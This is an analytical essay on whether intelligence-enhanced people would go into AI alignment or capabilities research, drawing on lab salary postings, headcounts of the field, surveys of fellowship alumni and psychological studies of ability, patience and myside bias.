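Money can pay for posts, time and computers, and it can make an unfamiliar field look like a safe career. The survey on grant design found that it has much less influence over how people use the freedom it gives them. An enhanced researcher who found capabilities work more interesting might take an alignment fellowship for its prestige and return to capabilities work within a few years. The fund would do better to find people who already wanted to work on alignment and remove their financial reasons not to.

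For an enhanced cohort, the fund would also have to last for decades. A child conceived in 2027 would be choosing a graduate program around 2050, and would want to know that the field would still have jobs in 2060. A donor could offer that assurance more credibly with an endowment than with yearly donations. Providing $100 million a year at a 4 percent spending rate would require a $2.5 billion endowment, and the donor would have to commit the money without knowing whether alignment would still be an open problem when the children grew up.

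## Pay and headcounts in AI today

An alignment fund hiring an able young researcher in 2026 competes with employers who pay about $1 million a year. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives that figure as typical pay for an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab, and more than $30 million for the few best-paid people. The table also includes a rough pay range for computer science professors at American universities.

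| Position | Approximate yearly pay | Multiple of a postdoc's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | $50,000 | 1 |
| Computer science professor | $100,000 to $250,000 | 2 to 5 |
| Ordinary frontier-lab researcher | $1 million | 20 |
| Best-paid researchers | over $30 million | over 600 |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the industry, calls its figures ballpark estimates. The postdoc figure comes from National Science Foundation data. The figure for ordinary lab researchers comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, and covers two middle grades at OpenAI. The figure for the best paid comes from news reports. A large part of the $1 million is probably company shares, since labs advertise much lower base salaries.

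### Why the gaps are so wide

Epoch AI thinks the best-paid researchers may be much less than 30 times as good as their colleagues, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace one better person. A singer meets both conditions, but even the best plumber in a city can't serve everyone in it, because a plumber fixes one sink at a time. In American wage data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

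AI research meets both conditions too. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same handful of models serves all of them, so one improvement reaches everybody. Extra staff can't easily make up for a lack of talent because computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run. Epoch AI imagines a lab with enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something from two of the ten, and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much because they get the same two results.

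Competition between labs raises pay further. If a company believes that the winner will automate a large part of human work, even a small improvement in its chances of winning is worth a lot of money. Some of the pay also has little to do with talent. Senior researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival labs haven't run, and many manage teams. An enhanced 22-year-old would have neither advantage, so would probably start nearer to $1 million than to $30 million.

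A large cohort might push down its own members' pay at the labs, as it might in finance. Epoch AI mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search independently for ideas, and each finds a fixed fraction of those that remain. If that fraction is a fifth, the first researcher finds 20 percent of all the ideas, the fifth adds about 8 percent and the twentieth adds 0.3 percent. On these assumptions, the twentieth enhanced recruit would be worth little to a lab that already had 19. The model leaves out division of labor, so it probably exaggerates how much the value of each additional recruit falls.

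### The largest offers

The headline sums are reported offers to a few people. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, cite a report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a startup. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes offers from Meta of up to $300 million over four years. It also repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion. He joined Meta a few months later, on terms that aren't clear.

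The people named in the article had built models or run companies, and none was known for alignment research. The superstar effect would explain this, because a better training method can quickly reach nearly a billion users. Research into how a future system might deceive its developers has no comparable market, however important it is.

Pay has also changed quickly, so any prediction of what a lab will pay in the 2040s is a guess. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's staff cost about $345,000 each, which people then thought remarkable.

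### Alignment and capabilities pay inside one lab

A person who chooses alignment could earn less for two reasons. An alignment team might pay less than a capabilities team in the same lab, and a nonprofit or university might pay less than a lab for any kind of research. Discussions of the career objection often don't distinguish between the two.

The labs' job postings are the best public evidence on pay within a lab, because California requires employers to state a salary range. The alignment column in the table uses OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). For capabilities, the table uses OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* (a job designing new model architectures), Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer,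 Pretraining, DeepMind*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Lab | Alignment | Capabilities | Gap at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $295,000 to $500,000 | $300,000 to $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Anthropic | $350,000 to $500,000 | $350,000 to $850,000 | $350,000 |
| Google DeepMind | $174,000 to $253,000 | $174,000 to $252,000 | none |

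These are base salaries, and all three companies add shares. Alignment and capabilities jobs pay almost the same at the bottom of the range. At Google DeepMind they also pay the same at the top, and the alignment job is arguably the better deal because it requires three years' experience, while *Research Engineer, Gemini Code Post-training, DeepMind* (2026) requires five.

The top of the salary range matters more for an enhanced cohort, whose members would presumably be among the best applicants. Someone who could earn the highest salary on either side would give up 17 percent of base pay to do alignment at OpenAI and 41 percent at Anthropic. Sanders and Schneier put the pay cut that scientists in industry accept for the freedom to publish at about 20 percent. OpenAI's gap is slightly smaller than that, and Anthropic's is about twice as large.

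Anthropic's pretraining range may be wide because it covers more senior people. Posted ranges also vary a good deal. Earlier Anthropic postings offered $315,000 to $340,000 for the same alignment job and $340,000 to $425,000 for *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. An even older posting, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, went as high as $600,000. OpenAI has advertised another alignment job, on overseeing AI systems, at $250,000 to $445,000. Capabilities work has the higher maximum pay in most of these comparisons, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which postings are compared.

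Some jobs involve both alignment and capabilities. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* role pays $295,000 to $445,000 for advancing "the frontier of AI alignment and capabilities." Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) role pays $350,000 to $500,000, the same range as the alignment team, for improving the abilities, alignment and safety of finished models.

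### Pay outside the labs

The pay gap between labs and everyone else is much larger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with one of the biggest safety teams outside the labs, has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, or roughly $85,000 to $195,000. The best-funded American nonprofits pay considerably more, but they can't offer shares in a frontier lab.

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which pay even less. The best known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Its fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Fellows don't seem to come for the money. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 30 percent said they would have come without a stipend, though it is much easier to go unpaid for a summer than for a whole career.

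An alignment researcher at a frontier lab may give up little or no pay, while one at a university could give up more than $800,000 a year. If the labs' alignment teams do the work that needs doing, pay is a weak reason to expect enhanced people to avoid alignment.

AI labs hire mainly for experiments on current models. Anthropic wants alignment researchers with significant engineering experience who prefer fast-moving group projects to "extensive solo efforts." Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement depends on philosophical problems that a few people might think about for years, which is close to the opposite of that job. Anyone working on those problems would probably have to do it at a university or nonprofit, or on a grant, and would lose most of a lab salary. The career objection is therefore much stronger for theoretical alignment than for experimental work.

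### How many people work on each side

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The estimate is the sum of guesses at the number of full-time equivalents at each of 68 active organizations, based largely on their websites. It includes people outside alignment in the strict sense, such as those who test models for dangerous abilities or protect them from hackers. Roughly 500 more people worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy.

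The true number is probably higher. The list covers organizations that focus on safety, so it leaves out researchers elsewhere who spend half their time on alignment and half on improving benchmark scores. It also misses many university and Chinese groups. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 people doing technical work, while the list has 10. If the list undercounts every organization by the same proportion, the 2025 total would be about 1,100. The field has been growing by about 21 percent a year, so it would have between 750 and 1,350 people in 2026.

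Very few of them work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, which enhancement advocates consider the most important work. The list has three active groups in this area, which employ about eight people in total. Even if the list missed three quarters of the people in the area, 20 enhanced researchers would still be a big addition.

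Capabilities researchers are harder to count because the labs don't publish a breakdown of their staff. The jobs site Simplify lists Anthropic and OpenAI at 5,001 to 10,000 employees each in its copies of the job postings for Anthropic's *Research Engineer* and OpenAI's *Researcher*, but those figures cover all staff. If 10 to 30 percent of them do capabilities research, which is a guess, the two companies together have 1,000 to 6,000 such researchers. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs must add thousands more. Including academics and the rest of the industry would bring the total to tens of thousands, since NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, alone draws well over 10,000 people.

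Capabilities researchers therefore outnumber alignment researchers, but the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 1 to about 40 to 1. Part of the uncertainty comes from how to classify people whose work serves both. A hypothetical lab might have 100 researchers who do only alignment, 600 who do only capabilities and 300 on teams like OpenAI's reasoning group. Counting the 300 as capabilities researchers gives a ratio of 9 to 1, splitting them equally gives 3 to 1, and counting them as alignment researchers gives 1.5 to 1. Honest counts of the same lab could differ by a factor of six.

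### The money behind alignment

Foundations and other donors give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, including policy work. More than half of it probably comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. This doesn't include what the labs spend on their own alignment teams, which they don't publish. Sanders and Schneier report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. Most of that pays for buildings and chips, so the gap in spending on people is smaller. Still, a single pay offer of $75 million a year would use up a noticeable part of what donors give.

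Donations may soon grow a great deal. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Fortune* reported that each of its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Many employees also hold shares, and Anthropic's job postings list a program that matches equity donations. Nobody has promised that these gifts will go to alignment, and some will surely go to global health or other causes. But if $5 billion went into an alignment endowment that spent 4 percent a year, the field would have another $200 million annually, twice the imaginary fund in the discussion of research grants. The value of the gifts would depend on the success of Anthropic, which earns its money by selling more capable models.

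Only 30 to 60 people in the world work as grantmakers in AI safety, and they already pass over promising projects because they don't have time to examine them. Doubling the money without doubling the number of grantmakers would probably favor large, established organizations, since approving a $10 million grant takes little more work than approving a $100,000 one. Busy funders would have the most trouble judging projects like a brilliant 24-year-old's strange theoretical work.

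### Where people trained in alignment went

Alumni of alignment programs mostly stay in the field. MATS trained 446 fellows in its first four years, and says about 80 percent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded safety startups. Of the 72 people from its first four programs who replied to its 2024 survey, 78 percent were doing alignment research and one person (1.4 percent) was working on capabilities.

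Two more alumni who chose "capabilities" replied too late for MATS to include them in its statistics. Of the three, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another described the work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic," and the third was at an incubator for startups intended to make AI safer. Only the first had clearly moved to capabilities work. However, fewer than half of the eligible alumni answered the survey, and those working on stronger models might well have preferred not to tell an alignment charity.

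Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids this problem by using public profiles. Clay collected LinkedIn pages for 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS and several that train people for policy work or journalism. About 80 percent of alumni were still in AI safety, and about 30 people (4.5 percent) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of those 30 may be in policy or security. Clay classified the profiles quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of safety work, and warns that the results are only a rough guide. Even if everyone who left AI safety had gone into capabilities, they would make up only about one in five alumni.

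These figures cover only people who had already decided to apply for an alignment or AI policy program, many of whom had turned down something better paid to attend. They suggest that an enhanced person who tried alignment would probably stay, but not how many would try it. The training can also help capabilities work. In a 2025 survey by MATS, alumni most often said that the program had improved their technical skills (32 people) or strengthened their resume (30), and a capabilities team would value both.

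Experienced safety researchers have moved between labs more visibly than they have moved into capabilities work. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told *Fortune* that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Also that month, John Schulman, one of the former Olympiad contestants on OpenAI's founding team, left for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment. About six months later he joined Thinking Machines Lab, which builds AI models. Because careers like his include both kinds of work, a survey could misclassify such researchers depending on when it was taken.

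New AI PhDs increasingly go to companies. According to Stanford's AI Index, 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022 and 20 percent in universities, compared with about 40 percent each in 2011. Those figures predate most of the recent rise in pay. Sanders and Schneier also cite a 2025 model of which academics leave for industry, based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to leave in the following year as researchers ten years into their careers with average citations.

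This result is striking if you expect enhanced people to be highly cited at 30. But it compares people who differ in both age and success, so it doesn't show how much success alone matters. It contrasts with the MIT and Putnam evidence, in which the strongest students were the most likely to stay in science and avoid finance. Both results make sense if very able researchers want to do research and no longer think they need a university to do it. In that case, an enhanced cohort would lose fewer people to banks than critics expect, and more to frontier labs.

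### Whether jobs or people are scarcer

Junior applicants greatly outnumber junior jobs. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The field's programs will probably train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If technical AI safety grows 21 percent from a base of 750 to 1,350 people, it will add only about 160 to 280 jobs the following year. Some fellows want to work in policy, some return to a doctorate, and about one in nine does another fellowship, but the mismatch is still large. Jobs at frontier labs have been especially hard to get. Most fellows who stayed for an extension program in spring 2024 were aiming for a frontier lab, and MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

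MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and heard that technical organizations have too few senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organizations with money to spend leave posts empty or hire only people who can set their own direction from the first day. They trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the applicant far more than a degree, an interview or even a publication.

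Enhanced graduates would start as junior applicants like any others. If alignment organizations couldn't supervise them, some would be tempted by a capabilities team with more managers and more posts. A small group might ease the shortage of supervisors by learning unusually fast and soon supervising others. If 20 of them each trained three juniors at a time, the field could take on another 60 people, a substantial benefit even if none of the 20 ever solved a major problem. But high intelligence doesn't make someone a patient manager, and the people best suited to solitary theory may be the worst supervisors.

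The managers MATS interviewed currently want people who can run experiments quickly within an established line of research. Most of the technical organizations expected their need for people who invent new lines of research to grow within two years, because AI systems will do more of the routine work. They also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. If they are right, the remaining jobs will be closer to those advocates of enhancement have in mind, and there may be fewer of them. By the time a child conceived now finishes university, AI systems may well be better than people at inventing research directions too.

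### Whether such pay harms science

Sanders and Schneier, a data scientist and a security expert, argue that enormous individual salaries harm both science and universities. They say that science is mostly teamwork. Papers from 1900 to 2011 had more impact when larger groups wrote them, and thousands of people contributed to the detection of gravitational waves. Companies that pay these salaries are betting instead on the "10x engineer," who supposedly achieves ten times as much as a colleague. Universities that lose their best young researchers also lose work that no company would pay for, including independent criticism of the companies themselves.

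They advise universities to stay out of the bidding, raise pay for students and postdocs, limit it for famous professors, and attract people by offering intellectual freedom and a public purpose. They point to Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and a national computing center built and released with its data and methods. An alignment institute could try the same approach, and may find it easier than most universities would, because many of its applicants already believe the work is urgent.

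The best reply is that the salaries are small compared with the cost of the computers. A company that spends $50 billion on data centers and $75 million a year on one researcher adds 0.15 percent to its spending. If the researcher's judgment makes the experiments even 1 percent more productive, the gain is worth much more than the salary. Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments also weakens the argument from teamwork, because when a team can run only ten experiments, it matters a good deal who picks them, even though large teams may produce the best papers.

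This reply is a better defense of the companies' decisions than of their effect on everyone else. Epoch AI itself compares the race to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend large sums to trade a moment sooner and the public gains almost nothing. The pay is quite possibly sensible for each lab but harmful overall.

The disagreement matters for enhancement because the proposal, like the labs, bets on a few exceptional people. If Sanders and Schneier are right that institutions and teams achieve more than such individuals, a few people at 7 SDs would help alignment less than their supporters hope, and donors might do more good by spending the billions on ordinary researchers and their supervisors. A handful of extraordinary people could transform alignment if the labs are right, but every frontier lab would then have the same reason to hire them.

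## Whether greater intelligence would itself change the choice

Pay and job openings are a guide to where enhanced researchers would go only if those researchers weigh salaries, interests and risks roughly as other able people do. Greater intelligence might change how they weigh these things. Benson-Tilsen has argued that more able people would see the danger in AI and refuse to build it, but has also collected reasons to think they would be unusually drawn to AI. Psychologists' findings suggest that higher ability makes people somewhat more patient but hardly any kinder, and does little to help them judge arguments against something they already favor.

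### Seeing the danger

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen makes the hopeful argument that smarter people would realize sooner that pursuing AGI is a mistake. He argues that most leaders of capabilities research don't want everyone to die, and he believes AGI would kill everyone, including them. He compares this to an epidemic. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases and the rate of spread and know at once how worried to be and how soon. A sufficiently able AI researcher would likewise grasp how quickly a system might improve itself and how hard it would be to shut down.

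Benson-Tilsen concedes that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Most people would pull their arm away from a needle that had just been in someone with HIV, even though they can't see the virus, because they understand infection well enough to feel the threat. He expects greater intelligence to make the danger of AGI feel just as real.

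Benson-Tilsen also expects enhanced people to change other people's minds. Capabilities researchers can currently dismiss warnings from clever outsiders who don't know the technology. They would find it harder to dismiss a large number of people who were obviously smarter and better informed, if almost all of them said that nobody should build AGI. He calls this "Proof by Intimidation." It could slow capabilities research even if some of the less able enhanced people took jobs in it.

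People who see a danger in AI do not necessarily refuse to build it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building stronger models. Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, and more than a third put it at 10 percent or higher. Many of these people evidently see a danger and work on capabilities anyway. Some believe that a careful company should develop powerful AI first, and others believe that their own work makes no difference.

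A purely selfish person could take the job without making a mistake. Suppose that one more good researcher at a frontier lab raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The researcher's own added risk of death is about the same as from a 250-mile drive, which most people would accept for far less than $1 million a year. But across everyone alive, the added risk amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths. Greater intelligence might help the researcher work out both numbers, but only someone who cares about strangers will be much moved by the expected deaths.

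Proof by Intimidation also requires the enhanced people to agree with one another. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio came to believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and Bengio moved his own research to safety. LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken. All three are able and knowledgeable enough to follow the argument. If the enhanced people split in the same way, they would not intimidate anyone, and capabilities researchers could defend their work by citing the enhanced people who agreed with them.

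### What might draw them to capabilities research

Benson-Tilsen wrote a companion post, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, to look for the best reasons to think enhancement would make things worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause.

Several depend on Benson-Tilsen's distinction between Red and Blue capabilities research. Red research uses enormous training runs to scale up ideas that already work, while Blue research is speculative theorizing that a person can do at home. He thinks Red research is more likely at any given moment to set off runaway progress in AI, but Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

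Money and status attract people to Red research. Benson-Tilsen points out that the field has grown rapidly even though warnings about AI are now common. Enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and seeing the same salaries, so many might also choose Red research. Red companies also have the money and organization to find and recruit enhanced teenagers.

This is good evidence that warnings alone don't keep people out. It doesn't show that the pull increases with ability. Putnam winners were less likely than slightly weaker mathematicians to start in finance, which suggests that money may not attract the most able people most strongly. Benson-Tilsen's own reply is less convincing. He says that if society steers its smartest people into dangerous work, fixing that is another hard problem that needs more brainpower. But enhanced people would have to choose to work on that problem,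 and critics doubt that they would choose such work.

Blue research might appeal to enhanced people for its own sake. Benson-Tilsen suspects that very smart people like technical, ambitious work that is full of puzzles and can be done alone, and speculative AI theory fits that description. He thinks society strengthens the attraction. Some gifted children have few friends of their own ability, and bullying or a stifling school may lead them to believe that the world is not worth cooperating with. They may then prefer projects that have a huge effect and need nobody's permission. He doesn't know whether this describes 4 percent of AI researchers or 40 percent. A large enhanced cohort would give such children company, and he hopes they would then do science together instead of "trying to build a scientist."

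Theoretical alignment work would appeal to the same temperament. A person who enjoys working out what a mind is could use that understanding to build one or to make one safe, and the mathematics overlaps. Interest in puzzles therefore predicts that enhanced people will enter this area, but it is a poor guide to whether they will choose capabilities or alignment. Benson-Tilsen believes there is far more Blue research than alignment research. That probably favors capabilities, because a curious 19-year-old is more likely to come across Blue research first and to find a mentor there.

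Parents might also pass on the recklessness that Benson-Tilsen fears in early users, or enlist their children in a cause. A country that defied international pressure against enhancement might also defy limits on AI. Even a child from a modest family might become reckless after years of being smarter than everyone around them, or after being persecuted for being enhanced.

How much this matters depends on who can get the technology. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, partly because companies already sell embryo screening for disease risk, which gives the public a strong claim to the same tools. He also regards open access as the harder test, because an advocate can't assume that only good people will benefit. But open access weakens the worry about unusual families. If half of parents used enhancement, they would be ordinary on average. The worry applies mainly to the earliest children, who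 would also be the first to choose careers and would set an example for later ones.

### The millions who already have very high IQs

A commenter on the same post objects that the world already has very many highly intelligent people, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter is almost certainly Wei Dai, because Benson-Tilsen's reply mentions the commenter's time in cryptography research and estimate of their own IQ, and Dai discusses both in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025). Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, and a longtime contributor to AI safety and decision theory.

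Dai assumes a personal IQ of 145 and counts the people above it. Ten years ago, Dai says, they might have been ignoring the danger from AI because they had never thought about AI. Dai argues that this explanation no longer works, yet even the mathematician Terence Tao isn't working on the problem. Dai concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancing intelligence would leave humanity's worst weakness in place and might add harder problems.

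The size of the group depends heavily on the average IQ of the world's population. With a standard deviation of 15 and 8.2 billion people, the bell curve gives:

| Assumed world average | SDs from the average to 145 | Share above 145 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 90 | 3.67 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 million |

Dai first used the higher figure. Another comment in the thread pointed out that test makers set the average of 100 using people in rich, healthy countries, so the world average must be lower. Lowering it by 10 points removes about nine tenths of the group. But a single curve centered on 90 probably removes too many, because it ignores how much averages differ between countries. When Dai had AI models redo the estimate with separate averages for different regions, the totals were about 6 to 7.5 million. National IQ data are poor, and some samples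 cover only a country's best-educated cities, so none of these figures is precise.

Dai's conclusion doesn't depend much on which figure is right. If the world has 1,000 technical AI safety researchers and all of them have IQs above 145, they are still only 1 in 11,000 of the larger group or 1 in 1,000 of the smaller one. Intelligence alone isn't enough to make a person work on AI risk.

But the count can't show whether intelligence pushes people toward alignment or toward capabilities. Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 safety researchers have IQs above 145. Using the 11 million figure, a person above that line is then about 250 times as likely as anyone else to work on AI safety. If there are 20,000 capabilities researchers and a quarter of them are above 145, such a person is also about 250 times as likely to work on capabilities. The safety figure alone therefore isn't strong support for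 Benson-Tilsen. Both kinds of research demand high ability, so both employ a disproportionate number of very able people. To learn which kind higher ability leads people to choose, someone would have to test the two groups and compare their scores.

Benson-Tilsen's main reply is that strategic competence requires intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. He groups it with solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people and organizing large groups. In his view, a higher IQ lets people with the unknown traits do much more, while those without them can compensate with intelligence only inefficiently and with the help of other people's good ideas.

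A commenter on Dai's essay gives a hypothetical example of this kind of substitution. A therapist with an IQ of 155 and moderate empathy might do at least as well as one with an IQ of 130 and great empathy, because the first can think of more explanations for a client's trouble and rule out the wrong ones faster. The commenter adds that if there are many more people with very high IQs, more of them will also happen to rank high on the other traits.

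That is true, but the numbers may be small. If the unknown traits occur in one person in 1,000 and are unrelated to intelligence, a cohort of 1,000 enhanced people would contain one person with them. A cohort of a million would contain 1,000, which is roughly the number of people now working in technical safety. Benson-Tilsen's reply is therefore much stronger for a technology that many parents use than for a small program, unless intelligence far above 145 makes up for the missing traits better than he expects.

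Dai's essay suggests what two of the traits might be. One is distrust of one's own ideas, which Dai credits to an early career in cryptography, where other researchers quickly find the flaws in a bad proposal. The other is independence from employers, which Dai gained by retiring from paid work in their late twenties and could then say anything without worrying about a university or company. Dai thinks overconfidence and institutional pressure may delay important ideas by years or decades, and people with much higher IQs don't escape them. This is weak evidence because it is one person's explanation of their own success. But it points to a problem for any enhanced researcher at a frontier lab, where the pay gives people a strong reason not to conclude that their work is harmful.

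In discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai calls humans "really terrible at strategy" but still supports pausing AI and raising human intelligence as the best plan.

### Altruism, patience and biased reasoning

Psychologists have measured some of the traits that would affect the choice. The table shows each trait's correlation with ability in ordinary people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column multiplies each correlation by the 3.3 standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen hopes to add.

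| Trait | Correlation with ability | Implied change in an enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Patience about money | 0.23 | 0.76 SD more |
| Openness to ideas and experience | 0.20 | 0.66 SD more |
| Agreeableness | about 0 | about none |
| Concern about climate change | −0.09 | 0.30 SD less |

The last column is a generous guess, because it assumes that the correlations hold at intelligence levels far above those of the people tested, and that intelligence causes the other trait. Part of the link with patience might instead come from a secure home, which embryo editing would not provide, and which could both raise test scores and make waiting feel safe.

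The figure for patience comes from Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray, who combined 24 studies in 2008. Most of the studies asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and more intelligent people tended to wait. If the last column is right, the typical enhanced person would be more patient than about 78 percent of ordinary people. This might help alignment, where a researcher can work for years without knowing whether an idea is good. But the studies measured how people treat their own future, and a patient person could also spend 20 years on Blue capabilities research.

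Agreeableness, the personality trait that covers kindness and consideration, is the closest of these measures to altruism. In 2022, Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined results from more than 160,000 people and found that agreeableness had almost no relation to intelligence. In SMPY, the gifted students with more altruistic values were slightly more likely than others to leave science. Neither result suggests that raising intelligence would produce many more people who choose a career mainly to protect others.

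Experiments on cooperation look more encouraging. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones compared experiments run at American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. But these were repeated games, in which a player who cheats can expect the partner to retaliate, so clever players may cooperate out of self-interest. That could make enhanced leaders of rival labs better at keeping an agreement to slow down, provided that each could tell whether the others were keeping it, but it gives an individual researcher no reason to turn down a salary.

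Benson-Tilsen's hopeful argument relies most on intelligence leading people to the truth about a danger. Climate change offers a rough test, since it is also a large, slow and technical threat. In a 2012 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults about it. Overall, people who were better with numbers were very slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.09). But more scientifically literate and numerate people were slightly more worried if they held egalitarian values, and less worried if they favored hierarchy and free markets. Greater skill seems to have helped people defend the view their own side already held.

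The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have studied this tendency, called myside bias, more directly. In experiments they reported in 2007, 1,484 university students judged factual claims related to their own lives. Drinkers and nondrinkers, for example, judged whether drinking at college makes people more likely to become alcoholics later. The students favored answers that suited them, and eight comparisons showed very little sign that abler students did this less. In another of their experiments, 78 percent of American students would have banned a dangerous German car from American roads, but only 51 percent thought Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with higher SAT scores were about as biased as the rest. With Russell Meserve, Stanovich and West later found that abler people were, if anything, a little more likely to think themselves less biased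 than others.

Within the range of ability psychologists can test, intelligence gives almost no protection against this bias. But college students cover a narrow range of ability, and people might reason more carefully about extinction than about cars. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope for people well beyond Einstein's level who would catch themselves rationalizing, and no experiment can include such people.

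The timing of an enhanced person's first exposure to the case for danger could therefore matter a great deal. A 16-year-old with no stake in AI has little to lose by accepting it. The same person at 26, with a frontier-lab salary and friends on the same team, would be strongly motivated to find a flaw in it and exceptionally able to invent one. People who start in alignment would have the opposite bias, since their funding and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real.

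### Ordinary motives and the conditions for trusting them

If intelligence doesn't improve people's motives, the proposal depends on the motives they already have. Yudkowsky and Soares think those motives are good enough. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and that the smartest humans share the basic goodwill of the rest of us. An AI system, by contrast, might have goals that no human would recognize.

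The same similarity alarms one critic of the biological route. Ordinary people want power, pleasure and status, and some of them lie and plot to get them. Wealth and power tend to make people worse. Developers can copy an AI system, inspect its internal workings and return it to an earlier version, none of which is possible with a person. Each enhanced child would also be different, so raising one trustworthy genius would not guarantee that the next would be trustworthy. If a tenth of them were brilliant sociopaths, society could hardly imprison them before they had done anything wrong.

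This critic worries mainly about enhanced people taking control of society, but the argument is less alarming as a prediction about their careers. People with ordinary motives respond to pay, interesting work and their friends' opinions, so the evidence on MIT graduates and biologists would apply to them fairly well. Some would take the highest salary, and others would accept less for work they believed in.

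Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a group of enhanced researchers could have problems with incentives, and that fear of a power grab is reasonable. They expect to manage these problems if the recruits are visibly altruistic, the institution is well designed, and intelligence rises only slowly. The condition about altruism is the best supported, because intelligence seems to contribute so little to it. Slow enhancement would let colleagues check whether an adult's character had worsened before the next step, but an edited embryo receives the whole change at conception. The nearest equivalent for children would be a smaller gain in each generation, with each step taking 20 years or more.

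These conditions seem to conflict with Benson-Tilsen's open access, but an institution could apply them to hiring instead of enhancement. Any parents could use the technology, and 20 or 30 years later an alignment institute could hire the most altruistic of the resulting adults, though it would have no control over the others.

Another suggestion is to enhance character along with intelligence. In the discussion under *New cause area*, Riccardo Zucco proposes that a charity offering free cognitive enhancement could require recipients to accept a moral enhancement too, such as greater compassion, though he acknowledges that it is hard to decide what counts as moral improvement. A commenter under Dai's essay who works on germline engineering would be more optimistic if geneticists could predict personality better than they can now. This commenter thinks that five extra IQ points for everyone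 would make the world slightly saner, but is less sure about creating a few children with IQs above 160, because even if three out of four understood the dangers of an AI race, the fourth might find capabilities work so exciting that they join OpenAI or Anthropic.

Yudkowsky and Soares want frontier AI halted first, which would largely remove that temptation. They name OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division among the companies that can't be allowed to exist. Without those companies' jobs, most of the evidence on lab pay would no longer be relevant to the choice.

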